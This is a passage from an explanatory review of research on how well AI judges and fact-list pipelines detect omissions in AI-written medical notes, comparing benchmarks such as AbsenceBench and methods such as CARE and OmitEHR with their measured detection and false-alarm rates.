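None of the experiments described here settles whether fluent writing makes omissions harder to notice. Akpinar and colleagues measured how editing affects ratings, but did not remove particular facts and ask readers to find them. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues measured the effect of leaving features out, but did not compare smooth descriptions with rough ones. Ben Shoshan and colleagues suggest that AI summaries may narrow what users expect to see. That is a reasonable extension of their results, but their experiments used charts rather than summaries.

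Researchers could test whether fluency hides omissions more than fabrications by reusing the three notes proposed in the previous section, which state the penicillin allergy correctly, name the wrong drug or leave the allergy out. They would write each note once in polished prose and once in disjointed phrases. If polishing the prose reduced detection of the missing allergy by 20 percentage points and of the wrong drug by only 5, fluency would be hiding omissions more than fabrications. If both fell by the same amount, fluency would be a reason to worry about AI drafts in general, but it would not explain why omissions should be harder to detect.

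## Why AI checkers miss absent facts

Software doesn't tire or fall behind, so a clinic might have a second language model, which researchers call an AI judge, check every AI-written note against its transcript. In tests, AI judges usually detect added or altered content but often miss omissions. One reason is that developers have mostly built automatic checks to find fabrications, but even judges told to look for omissions miss most of them.

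### Checks that only look at what is there

According to Reiter, the usual way to detect hallucinations is to split a text into claims and check each one. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates this by breaking a text into single-fact statements and calculating the share that a reference source supports. This share is the text's precision, so a note that said only "Non-smoker" would score 100% if the source supported it.

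Researchers also write more about hallucination than omission. The ACL 2025 search described earlier found no papers on omission, and Reiter's search of EMNLP 2025, another large conference on language technology, found one, compared with 64 on hallucination. In papers up to early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. These searches probably miss some work that describes omissions with terms such as "coverage" or "completeness", but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

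Some judges have instructions to ignore omissions. Fox and colleagues at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, published the prompt of a judge that the company runs in production. The judge must decide whether a note contains a factual error, and its prompt includes the words "Omissions are NOT errors". This instruction makes sense because a good note leaves out much of the conversation, and a judge that flagged every missing detail would flag nearly every note. But a clinic told that the judge found no errors might wrongly assume that the note is complete.

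Reiter suggests that a language model could in principle check whether the important content is present, but does not know how well this works. Several experiments since 2025 have tested this.

### Missing lines in poems and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a much easier task than checking a medical note. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. Each model saw the original and the shortened version together and had to list the missing lines. The models didn't have to decide which lines were important, and a simple program could have found every missing line.

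The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on the number sequences and 87.3% on the poems, but only 30.9% on the code, where no model scored above 40%.

Fu and colleagues then gave three of the models the opposite task, inserting lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code at the same rate as they had deleted lines. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code, compared with 29.0% to 73.5% for deleted lines in the same material. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a block of code. Inserting lines from another poem or from similar code would have been a fairer test.

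Their proposed explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that language models use to draw on earlier parts of a text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a key, which is a list of numbers that works like a label. To find relevant information, the model computes another list of numbers, called a query, and compares it with the available keys:

weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

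Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the length of each list. Tokens whose keys match the query better get more weight, and the weights always add up to 1. A deleted line has no tokens in the shortened text, so it has no keys there. If the model searches that text for the line, the weight goes to other tokens, and nothing in the formula indicates that the search failed.

To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader. Nor are the markers a practical remedy, because, as Fox and colleagues point out, someone checking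 a note would have to know where the gap was before marking it.

Models also tended to do worse on the poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for anyone checking medical notes, where even a single missing fact may be important.

AbsenceBench may be a poor guide to today's models. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists only the original 14 models. A third-party leaderboard, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, has an entry from May 2026, but it is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than most of those 14. That entry used a pipeline that apparently has the model write code to compare the texts. It scored 98.6% on the poems and 100% on the number sequences, but only 44.7% on the code changes. An old model with the right tool can therefore beat every model that Fu and colleagues tested, at least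 when an omission is a whole deleted line.

### Building notes with a known gap

A judge looking for omissions in a medical note has to recognise facts that have been reworded and decide whether any missing ones matter, since an omission is rarely a whole deleted line. To test this, Fox and colleagues needed notes known to lack a particular fact.

AI models audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of acted and simulated consultations. They compared each note with its transcript and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The audit may have been too strict, since no clinician confirmed these counts, but the notes were clearly not safe to use as an answer key.

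Fox and colleagues therefore built the key from the transcripts, to which they added some consultations they had written themselves:

1. Claude Opus 5 listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Three further checks looked for facts that the transcript did not support, for trivia or important gaps, and for information from outside the transcript.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the existing note, which became the sound version.
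3. They made a copy with a single error, by removing one fact or by adding or altering one.
4. For the newly built omissions, models from two companies checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Of the 277 pairs they checked, 92 failed, and the researchers discarded them.

A test of the first step had the model extract facts from consultations for which people had already written lists. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, counting only the consultations whose new lists passed the checks.

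The main test used 495 of the 500 pairs, with 293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations. The additions and alterations all came from an earlier round of construction, while some omissions were newly built, so the two groups differ in more than the type of error. When Fox and colleagues compared the additions and alterations with only the newly built omissions, however, the gap in the best judge's performance grew slightly.

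A more serious doubt is whether the removed facts belonged in the notes. If a note was good enough without a fact, a judge that passed it was right. No independent clinician has confirmed that the facts belonged there, and Fox and colleagues call this the main unresolved question about their benchmark.

### Eight versions of the same judge

Fox and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge in their main tests and varied the design in three ways. In some designs the judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and in others it also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers prompted it either once or eight times, combining the eight answers. They tested all eight combinations of these choices, running each one three times on every note.

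The main measure was *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its sound twin, plus half the share of pairs that tie. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, the design that scored notes for support and completeness in a single call rated the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and tied the two notes in 63%. Its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585.

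The last two columns of the table show how often each design flagged notes when it saw them one at a time. A checker in a clinic would have to work this way, because it would have no correct version of the same note for comparison.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Calls | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omitted | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
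| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
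| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Half of the designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their omission scores near chance (0.5) were expected. The four designs with that instruction provide better evidence. They scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, which is above chance but far below their scores on added or altered content.

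The best design scored 0.69 when no trace of the fact remained in the note and 0.53 when a full second mention survived elsewhere. The lower score is easier to excuse because the information was still in the note, usually under another heading. But even on omissions that the benchmark grades as critical, the best design scored only 0.68.

### More flags, but no better separation

A judge can catch more omissions by flagging more notes. Suppose it rates each note from 0 to 10 and flags every note below a cut-off. If notes with omissions get about the same ratings as sound ones, raising the cut-off will catch more omissions but also flag more sound notes. To be useful, the judge has to rate notes with omissions lower than sound ones.

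Asking GPT-5.4 about completeness mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. In the single-call yes/no design, the share of notes with omissions that it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but the share of notes without omissions that it flagged also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%. Suppose a clinic had 1,000 notes, 150 of them with omissions. At the higher rates, GPT-5.4 would flag about 330 notes, including about 60 with omissions. A random selection of 330 notes would include about 50.

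Fox and colleagues saw the same effect in medical texts that contained wrong statements but no omissions. Adding a request to check completeness made the judge more likely to flag both flawed and sound texts. The share it flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8% for flawed texts and from 52.8% to 72.9% for sound ones. When the researchers set both versions of the judge to wrongly flag 10% of sound texts, both caught exactly the same share of errors.

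Deleting the line "Omissions are NOT errors" from the prompt for Composo's production judge did not help, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share of omissions it caught from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Paired discrimination was still only 0.556, compared with 0.886 for added or altered content under the original wording.

Asking a judge the same question eight times and taking a vote reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it helps little when the judge misses the same fact every time. On omissions, it raised paired discrimination by an average of 0.036.

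The researchers also tried to improve the best of the eight designs with an optimiser called GEPA, which tests a prompt on examples, uses a language model to analyse the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. On consultations that GEPA had not used, the winning prompt raised paired discrimination by 0.004, which is well within the noise. It caught 11 of 131 omissions, while the old prompt caught 17 at the same false-alarm rate.

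The researchers wrote a long prompt by hand, with eight worked examples about omissions. It scored 0.639 on omissions, about the same as the best simple design, but only 0.754 on added or altered content. The emphasis on omissions may have made the judge worse at detecting fabrications.

Fox and colleagues argue that all these remedies fail for the same reason. They change how hard the judge looks, or how it reports what it finds, but the question "is anything missing?" still gives it nothing specific to look for. If this explanation is right, judges should improve when given a list of facts to look for, and they do, as the next section describes.

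### Reasoning and other models

In all eight designs, GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off and could write at most 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose these tight limits to match the cost and speed that companies accept in practice. A careful person would also do badly if they had to answer without going through the transcript.

On a subset of 131 omissions, reasoning raised the paired discrimination of the single-call scoring design from 0.570 to 0.670, but it barely improved the hand-written prompt. Reasoning also improved the detection of added or altered content, so the gap between detecting that content and detecting omissions did not close, although the subset had only 20 pairs with added or altered content.

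The limit may also have held back the optimiser. In an early trial, the optimiser produced a prompt that told the judge to identify the important facts in the transcript before checking the note. Every candidate prompt ran without reasoning, so the judge had no room to do this. Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with reasoning, and it worked much better. They did not repeat the search with reasoning, so nobody knows whether the optimiser would have found an even better prompt.

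The choice of model matters too. Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompts. It showed the same kind of gap, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But with the prompt that asked for a score on support and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of sound ones, whereas GPT-5.4 had flagged 4.7% and 5.7%. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning completely, so either the model or its reasoning could explain the improvement.

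These results show that AI judges can detect some omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about a fifth of the omissions in a single call, with few false alarms. Newer models have replaced both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and they may do better.

Judges may also do better on real notes than on the constructed ones. Fox and colleagues ran the best GPT-5.4 design on notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The judge flagged 29.9% of the 87 notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of 174 notes in which the audit had found nothing wrong. But the 87 notes contained 284 verified errors of all kinds, so the judge may have flagged many of those notes for something other than the omission.

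Composo has a commercial interest in these results because it sells evaluation tools and the study recommends a method its researchers designed. But the researchers reported that Composo's own judge did poorly on omissions, and they released their prompts and benchmark for others to check.

Other teams have found similar weaknesses. Fox and colleagues report that DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges rating the completeness of medical chatbots' answers did little better than chance, and that better prompts mostly changed how often the judges flagged a problem. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) tested a judge of clinical notes in three languages and found that it reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications.

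Fox and colleagues also mention a study that points the other way. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested classifiers on replies from mental-health chatbots. Fox and colleagues note that its F1 scores depend on how common each error is, so the scores are not directly comparable with paired discrimination. The study's results are also mixed. One classifier built on GPT-4o's output had an F1 score of 0.68 for hallucinations, and another had 0.64 for omissions, a difference well within the study's reported variation.

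### Reviewing an answer key

Chen and colleagues, whose proof about incomplete answer keys was discussed earlier, also tested how well models review such keys. They used 240 keys from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, each listing the words that fit a definition. They showed models the correct key, a version with two wrong words added, and a version with two correct words deleted, and asked which words to remove or add.

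| Model | Wrong additions caught | Deleted words recovered | Words wrongly added per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong additions about six or seven times as often as deletions. The largest recovered many more of the deleted words, but it also proposed more than five extra words for a key that was already correct. A person using it as a reviewer would have to sort through them all. WordNet does not list every synonym, so some of the extra words may have been good answers, and the false-alarm count is probably somewhat too high.

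In one respect, this task is harder than checking a note, because the model itself has to think of the missing word. Chen and colleagues removed that difficulty in a second test with a newer model, GPT-5.1. They gave it the kind of 15-word list and exact rule described earlier, along with a key that should have listed every word that fitted the rule. To find an omission, the model only had to go through the 15 words.

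GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the wrong additions and 63.6% of the deletions, but it also proposed removals for 64.0% of the correct keys and additions for 54.4%. Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, which leaves 30 percentage points for wrong additions and 9 for deletions, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

This subtraction is probably too harsh. GPT-5.1 got credit for a deletion only if it named the exact missing word, while any unnecessary addition to a correct key counted as a false alarm. A model that added words at random would therefore raise many false alarms, recover few of the deleted words, and have an adjusted score below zero. So GPT-5.1 may well have found some real omissions, even though someone who saw only its suggestions could not have told which to trust.

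## Checking a text against a list of facts drawn from the source

An AI judge can usually tell whether a note mentions a specific fact, such as a penicillin allergy, even though it often can't tell whether anything is missing. Several research teams have therefore built checkers that start with a list of facts from the source and ask a yes-or-no question about each one. These checkers catch more omissions than most ordinary judges, but a person or a program still has to decide which facts to list and which of them matter.

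### Earlier fact lists

The approach predates modern language models. In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method for scoring summaries of news articles. Several people summarise the same articles, and annotators break these summaries into short statements. A statement's weight is the number of people who included it. The annotators look for each statement in the summary under test. That summary's score is the total weight of the statements it contains, divided by the highest total possible for that number of statements. If four people summarised the consultation about the cough, and all four mentioned the penicillin allergy but only one mentioned that the patient doesn't smoke, the allergy would weigh four times as much as the fact about smoking.

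The Pyramid method decides which facts a summary should include by counting how many human summaries of the source contain each one. It needs several human summaries of every source, so it isn't practical for a clinic that uses software to avoid writing notes by hand.

MED-OMIT, which Schumacher and colleagues released in 2023, takes its facts from the source instead. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method extracts single facts from a medical conversation and uses a language model to identify those missing from the note. It then weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. It would probably give a high weight to the weekend in the pigeon loft, which points to a rare pneumonia. It might give little weight to the penicillin allergy, which affects the patient's treatment but not her diagnosis.

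### Four stages

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works in four stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript and writes a numbered list of clinically important facts, with evidence for each. It never sees the note, which could influence what it lists. Software searches the prompt for passages from the note and stops the run if it finds any.
2. GPT-5.5 audits the list against the transcript. It removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or out of place in a note, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. On average, this shortens the list from 39.2 facts to 37.6.
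3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each listed fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, in case they affect how hard it looks.
4. GPT-5.5 searches the note again for the facts marked absent. To overturn a verdict, it has to quote the relevant words, and software confirms that they really are in the note.

The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

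For the note that omits the allergy, the first stage should list "Penicillin caused hives" and quote the patient. The audit should grade this fact as critical, because the researchers' rubric gives an omitted drug allergy as an example of a critical error. GPT-5.4 would find no allergy in the note, and the second search would find nothing to quote. The doctor would receive a flag that names the allergy and points to the patient's words, and could confirm the omission in seconds.

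The pipeline flags the allergy only if all four stages work. If each stage handled it correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the pipeline would flag it about 66% of the time.

The last stage may not be worth running. In one test, it overturned 79 of 299 findings that a fact was absent, but barely changed the share of flawed notes that the pipeline could detect.

### Turning 38 answers into one flag

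A simpler way to use the answers would be to calculate the share of listed facts that the note contains and flag notes with a low share. This works poorly because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the share by less than three percentage points. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the share averaged 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a subset of the benchmark, a cut-off on the share caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same answers and the same 2.1% false-alarm rate.

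The researchers devised that rule after seeing the answers, which could have made it look better than it is. But the rule did at least as well on the benchmark notes they had not used to devise it.

They also tested whether the list alone is enough by giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asking for a single score. The judge's paired discrimination, which measures how reliably it rates a flawed note below its sound counterpart, rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which asked for a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.786. About a third of the improvement therefore seems to come from having the list, and the rest from having to give a verdict on each fact. Even with the list, the single-score judge used only four different scores for 198 notes.

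### A single prompt that does the same job

Fox and colleagues' other method needs only one prompt, which the optimiser GEPA wrote in the early trial from the previous section. The prompt tells the judge to mentally list the important facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contains them. None of GEPA's starting prompts included that step. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 gave most sound notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

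The table compares both methods with the best ordinary judge from the previous section. The last two columns come from a test on real notes.

| Method | Benchmark notes with an omission flagged | Sound benchmark notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
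| Optimised prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods are clearly better than the ordinary judge on the benchmark, though they still miss most omissions. They do better on omissions graded as critical, where the pipeline catches 39.7% and the optimised prompt 58.9%.

The optimised prompt is also cheaper, at about 5 cents a run. The three runs used for the benchmark figures cost about 14 cents in total, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But the prompt flags a note only by giving it a low score, so a doctor has to reread the note without knowing what to look for.

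It is less certain that the inventory makes the optimised prompt work. When GPT-5.4 could reason, an ordinary prompt with no inventory step had almost the same paired discrimination as the optimised one (0.670 compared with 0.669). Fox and colleagues did not test whether GPT-5.4 would also give sound notes a 10 with the ordinary prompt, which would have made the same cut-off possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave most sound notes a 10 with an ordinary prompt. When the researchers flagged every note it scored below 10, they caught 44.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 9.6% of sound ones.

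The pipeline's advantage was also smaller with Gemini. When Gemini checked the facts, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions in a subset of the benchmark, compared with 16.5% for Gemini as an ordinary judge. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A better model may benefit less from a list, although the pipeline's flags would still be more useful because they name the missing fact.

### Why the thresholds failed on real notes

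Fox and colleagues ran both methods on the same scribe notes that the ordinary judge had checked, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no known error. Both methods kept the benchmark's flagging rules, and both flagged far more notes of each kind than the judge did.

The main reason is that the benchmark's sound notes are unusually complete. The researchers had repaired them against lists of facts, which nobody had done for the scribes' notes. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note in both tests, but marked an average of 2.0 as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark.

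The optimised prompt had a similar problem. Its cut-off works only if sound notes score a perfect 10. Between 90% and 94% of the benchmark's sound notes scored 10, but only 56% of the real notes with no known error did.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The audit's reviewers rejected most of the omissions they considered, so a note in which they found nothing wrong could still lack something important. The actual false-alarm rates are therefore probably below 22.4% and 44.2%, by an unknown amount.

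If these rates are accurate, checking the flagged notes would take a lot of work. Suppose again that 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have omissions. At the benchmark rates, the pipeline would flag about 60 notes, including 37 with omissions. At the rates for real notes, it would flag about 268, including 78 with omissions. The optimised prompt would flag about half of the notes, and only a quarter of those would have omissions.

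A clinic could choose a stricter cut-off. When the researchers flagged real notes only if they scored below 8 with the optimised prompt, they caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They chose this cut-off using the same notes they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. A clinic would also have to set the cut-off for its own scribe, because the false-alarm rate under the original rule ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. The researchers did not try to adjust the pipeline in the same way.

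The pipeline's flags often identified the right problem. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those, a fact it flagged matched the audit's finding. The researchers identified matches by counting shared words, which is a rough method, and a stricter count reduces the 34 to 26.

### Learning importance from old summaries

OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues released in 2026, uses every sentence in the patient's record as its list instead of extracting facts, so nothing can be left off the list before the checking begins. The hard part is ranking hundreds of sentences by importance.

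OmitEHR learns this ranking from clinicians' past summaries and checks a new summary against only the top 100 sentences. GPT-5-mini labelled which sentences the past summaries reflected, and a much smaller language model learned to predict those labels from each sentence's wording, the type of note and section it comes from, and how often it recurs.

Lin and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a sentence that a clinician had used above one that the clinician had not. The small model did so 82.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini 80.6%. A simple model based only on which words a sentence contained did so 76.7% of the time, so much of what the small model learned may be vocabulary. The test relied on GPT-5-mini's labels, which agreed only moderately with clinicians' labels, so small differences may not mean much.

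The clinicians' review of 25 summaries is better evidence. They accepted many more suggestions from OmitEHR than from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini scored every sentence. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR's ten suggestions included at least one that both clinicians accepted, compared with 12 for the other pipeline. Checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

Learning from past summaries may work best for the kinds of facts that clinicians usually include. The model would probably have more trouble learning that cleaning out a pigeon loft matters, since few past summaries would mention one. Lin and colleagues did not test unusual facts separately.

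### Flags with a statistical guarantee

None of the methods so far lets a hospital decide in advance how many omissions it is willing to miss. Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to do this. GPT-5-mini rates every sentence in the source five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. Each rating is 1, 0.5 or 0, and CARE averages them. It flags a sentence if

importance ≥ τ and 1 − coverage ≥ γ

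where τ and γ are two thresholds. Lower thresholds catch more omissions but flag more sentences.

The researchers chose the thresholds using documents whose omissions GPT-5 had already labelled. They wanted CARE to miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average. They arranged 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pair that flags every sentence and moving towards stricter ones. They tested the pairs in turn to see whether the data were strong enough to rule out an average miss rate above 15%, and stopped at the first pair that failed. From the pairs that passed, they chose the one that flagged the fewest sentences.

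Fixing the order in advance matters because anyone who tries hundreds of pairs and picks a favourite may find one that passes by luck. With a fixed order, the researchers can be 95% confident that the chosen pair meets the target.

It takes at least 19 labelled documents to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a checker misses every omission in 15% of documents and none in the rest. Such a checker would catch every omission in 18 documents 5.4% of the time (0.85¹⁸). With 19 documents, the chance falls to 4.6%.

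The two thresholds must also pass the test together. When the researchers tested only the importance threshold and then added an untested coverage threshold, CARE missed 19% to 50% of omissions, depending on the type of document, because the coverage threshold removed flags from real omissions.

With both thresholds tested, CARE met its target on all five types of document, missing between 2% and 10% of omissions on average. But it had to flag a large part of the longer sources. Bedi and colleagues used a separate threshold to flag possible fabrications, which allows a comparison:

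| Source | Sentences in the source | Source sentences flagged as possible omissions | Summary sentences flagged as possible fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Consultations | 52 | 15 | 4 |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 71 | 2 |
| Research articles | 169 | 122 | 1 |
| Discharge records | 359 | 236 | 8 |

A reviewer of an average discharge record would have to consider 236 sentences for omissions and only eight for fabrications. At five seconds a sentence, checking for omissions would take about 20 minutes, while reading the whole record would take 30. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because the guarantee for fabrications is different and limits the share of documents with any unflagged fabrication to 15%.

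The labels may explain much of this burden. GPT-5 classed 61% of the sentences in the discharge records as omissions, but the summaries were a tenth as long as the records and could not have included so much. With a narrower inclusion criterion, CARE would probably need far fewer flags.

The guarantee covers the average across documents, so a particular summary may be much worse. In the longer types of document, CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of cases. The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels and on new documents resembling the old ones. When two clinicians labeled a small set of consultations, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the target.

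### Comparing words instead of facts

French hospitals often can't send patient records to an outside company's model. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents EmbedKDECheck, which runs on an ordinary processor and uses no large language model.

EmbedKDECheck first turns each word into a set of coordinates, so that words with similar uses are close together. It then estimates how densely the summary's words fill the space around any point x:

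density(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the positions of the summary's words, and K is a bell-shaped curve that gives more weight to nearby words. A source word gets a high omission score if it lies where the density is low. In the paper's example, the source says that a patient had a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) with no infection afterwards, but the summary says only that the patient had surgery. "Hepatectomy" and "infection" are far from the summary's words, so they get high scores. The summary's overall score is the highest score of any source word.

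The researchers tested EmbedKDECheck on 674 synthetic French medical reports, each with two summaries. GPT-4 wrote one summary from the full report and the other from a version with about half the sentences removed. EmbedKDECheck had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for two methods that asked GPT-4 to find omissions. Flagging every summary would have scored 0.67.

This is a much easier test than finding one missing fact, because half of the report was gone. The method also doesn't measure importance. In the note about the cough, the parking could get a high score although it doesn't belong there. "Penicillin" might get a low score, because the note mentions doxycycline and both are antibiotics. EmbedKDECheck may be a useful low-compute test for badly incomplete summaries, but there is little reason to rely on it to detect a single missing allergy.

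### Deciding which facts are critical

Fox and colleagues' pipeline flags a note only when a critical fact is missing, so its results depend heavily on how each fact is graded. When the researchers had it flag notes for missing supporting facts as well, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the sound ones, since a good note can leave out many supporting facts.

Grades of importance are unreliable without a written standard. The two models described earlier gave the same grade to 66% of 171 details, but most grades were "critical" or "supporting", so they would often have agreed by luck. Their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18). Their disagreements mostly went one way, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other called supporting.

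The researchers then wrote a rubric with three main questions. Would a competent doctor do something different because of the error? Does the error remove a safeguard, such as an allergy warning? Does it seriously weaken the note as a record? A yes to either of the first two makes the fact critical, and a yes to only the third makes it supporting. Agreement rose to 0.66 with this rubric, but the rise may partly reflect the change of graders and details. In a comparison closer to the original one, agreement was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is probably a fairer measure of the improvement.

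Consistent grades can still be too severe. With the rubric, one company's model graded 64% of a set of details critical, up from 51% without it. A doctor who co-wrote the study later reviewed ten facts for which the pipeline had flagged a note and, without seeing the pipeline's grades, rated only one critical. After reviewing the cases again with more context, the doctor rated six critical and considered all ten clinically important. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 errors from the scribe audit matched the existing grades on nine and differed by one grade on the other three.

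### Repeated facts and invented ones

Fact-by-fact checks almost always fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. The benchmark has 57 such notes. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the optimised prompt flagged four.

One example is the earlier version of the cough note that mentions the allergy only as the reason for doxycycline. In their instructions for the simpler version of the pipeline, Fox and colleagues even count a fact as present if it appears in an unexpected section. The pipeline is therefore wrong not to flag the allergy as missing only if the inclusion criterion requires it to appear in a particular place.

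There are good reasons to state this in a criterion. In 55 of the 61 notes of this kind that the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so someone who looked only under "Allergies" would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, but they have not tested this.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting fabrications, because a list of facts from the source has no entries for invented details. The note with the invented dose would probably pass, since it includes the fact that the woman takes amlodipine. On notes with added or altered content, scoring by the share of listed facts present gave a paired discrimination of 0.661, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary judge.

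This measure may even reward fabrication. In a test of ten notes that each contained a fabricated statement, the notes usually scored higher than matching versions without the fabrication. Ten notes are too few to establish this, but it is plausible because a note with more statements has more chances to seem to cover a listed fact. A clinic that used the pipeline would need a separate check for fabrications. The optimised prompt does not have this weakness, probably because it also has the judge compare every statement in the note with the transcript.

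### Whether the problem has only moved

If the list leaves out the pigeon loft, the pipeline won't check for it, and the note will pass even if it doesn't mention the loft. Like an incomplete note, a checker with an incomplete list can therefore give a false impression of completeness.

There is some evidence that language models can write fairly complete lists. In the extraction test described in the previous section, Claude Opus 5 recovered nearly all the facts on the human authors' lists and found 13 important facts missing from 7 of their 30 lists. But those consultations were clean, scripted text. On 57 recordings of doctors with actors as patients, the first version of the extraction prompt produced 19 lists with serious problems, partly because it turned garbled speech into definite facts. After several corrections, the researchers had to discard only four lists.

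A longer list of facts does not always make the check more reliable. One simple method listed about 62 facts per consultation, without an audit, and flagged any note that did not fully cover all of them. It flagged 98.7% of the sound notes.

For short consultations, judging whether a missing fact matters now seems harder than detecting that it is missing. On a subset of notes with no remaining trace of the removed fact, the simpler version of the pipeline had a paired discrimination of 0.935, meaning it nearly always detected that the flawed note contained less than the sound version. But the full pipeline, which has to decide whether to flag a note without seeing a sound version, flagged only 34% of the same flawed notes. Sound notes also omit some listed facts, so a missing fact isn't enough to justify a flag.

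The problem is now deciding which facts to list and how to grade them, which people can work on more easily. A doctor could read a list of 38 facts in about three minutes, at five seconds each, and correct a grade or add a missing fact, such as the pigeon loft. A clinic could also change the rubric once and apply it to every note. Neither is possible when a judge gives only a single score.

The list could also help software write a better note. Lin and colleagues suggest sending likely omissions back to the model that wrote the summary so that it can revise the text. But if a scribe wrote its notes from the same list the checker used, any fact missing from the list would also be missing from the note, and the checker would not detect the omission.

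## Estimating how much is missing without a complete list

Even without a complete list of the important facts, a clinic can estimate how many its notes leave out. It needs people who can recognise an important fact when they see one, as the clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study did with patients they had never treated. Auditors, lawyers, ecologists and software engineers have ways to estimate what a search has missed, and most of these methods could also work on summaries.

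### Testing a ledger in both directions

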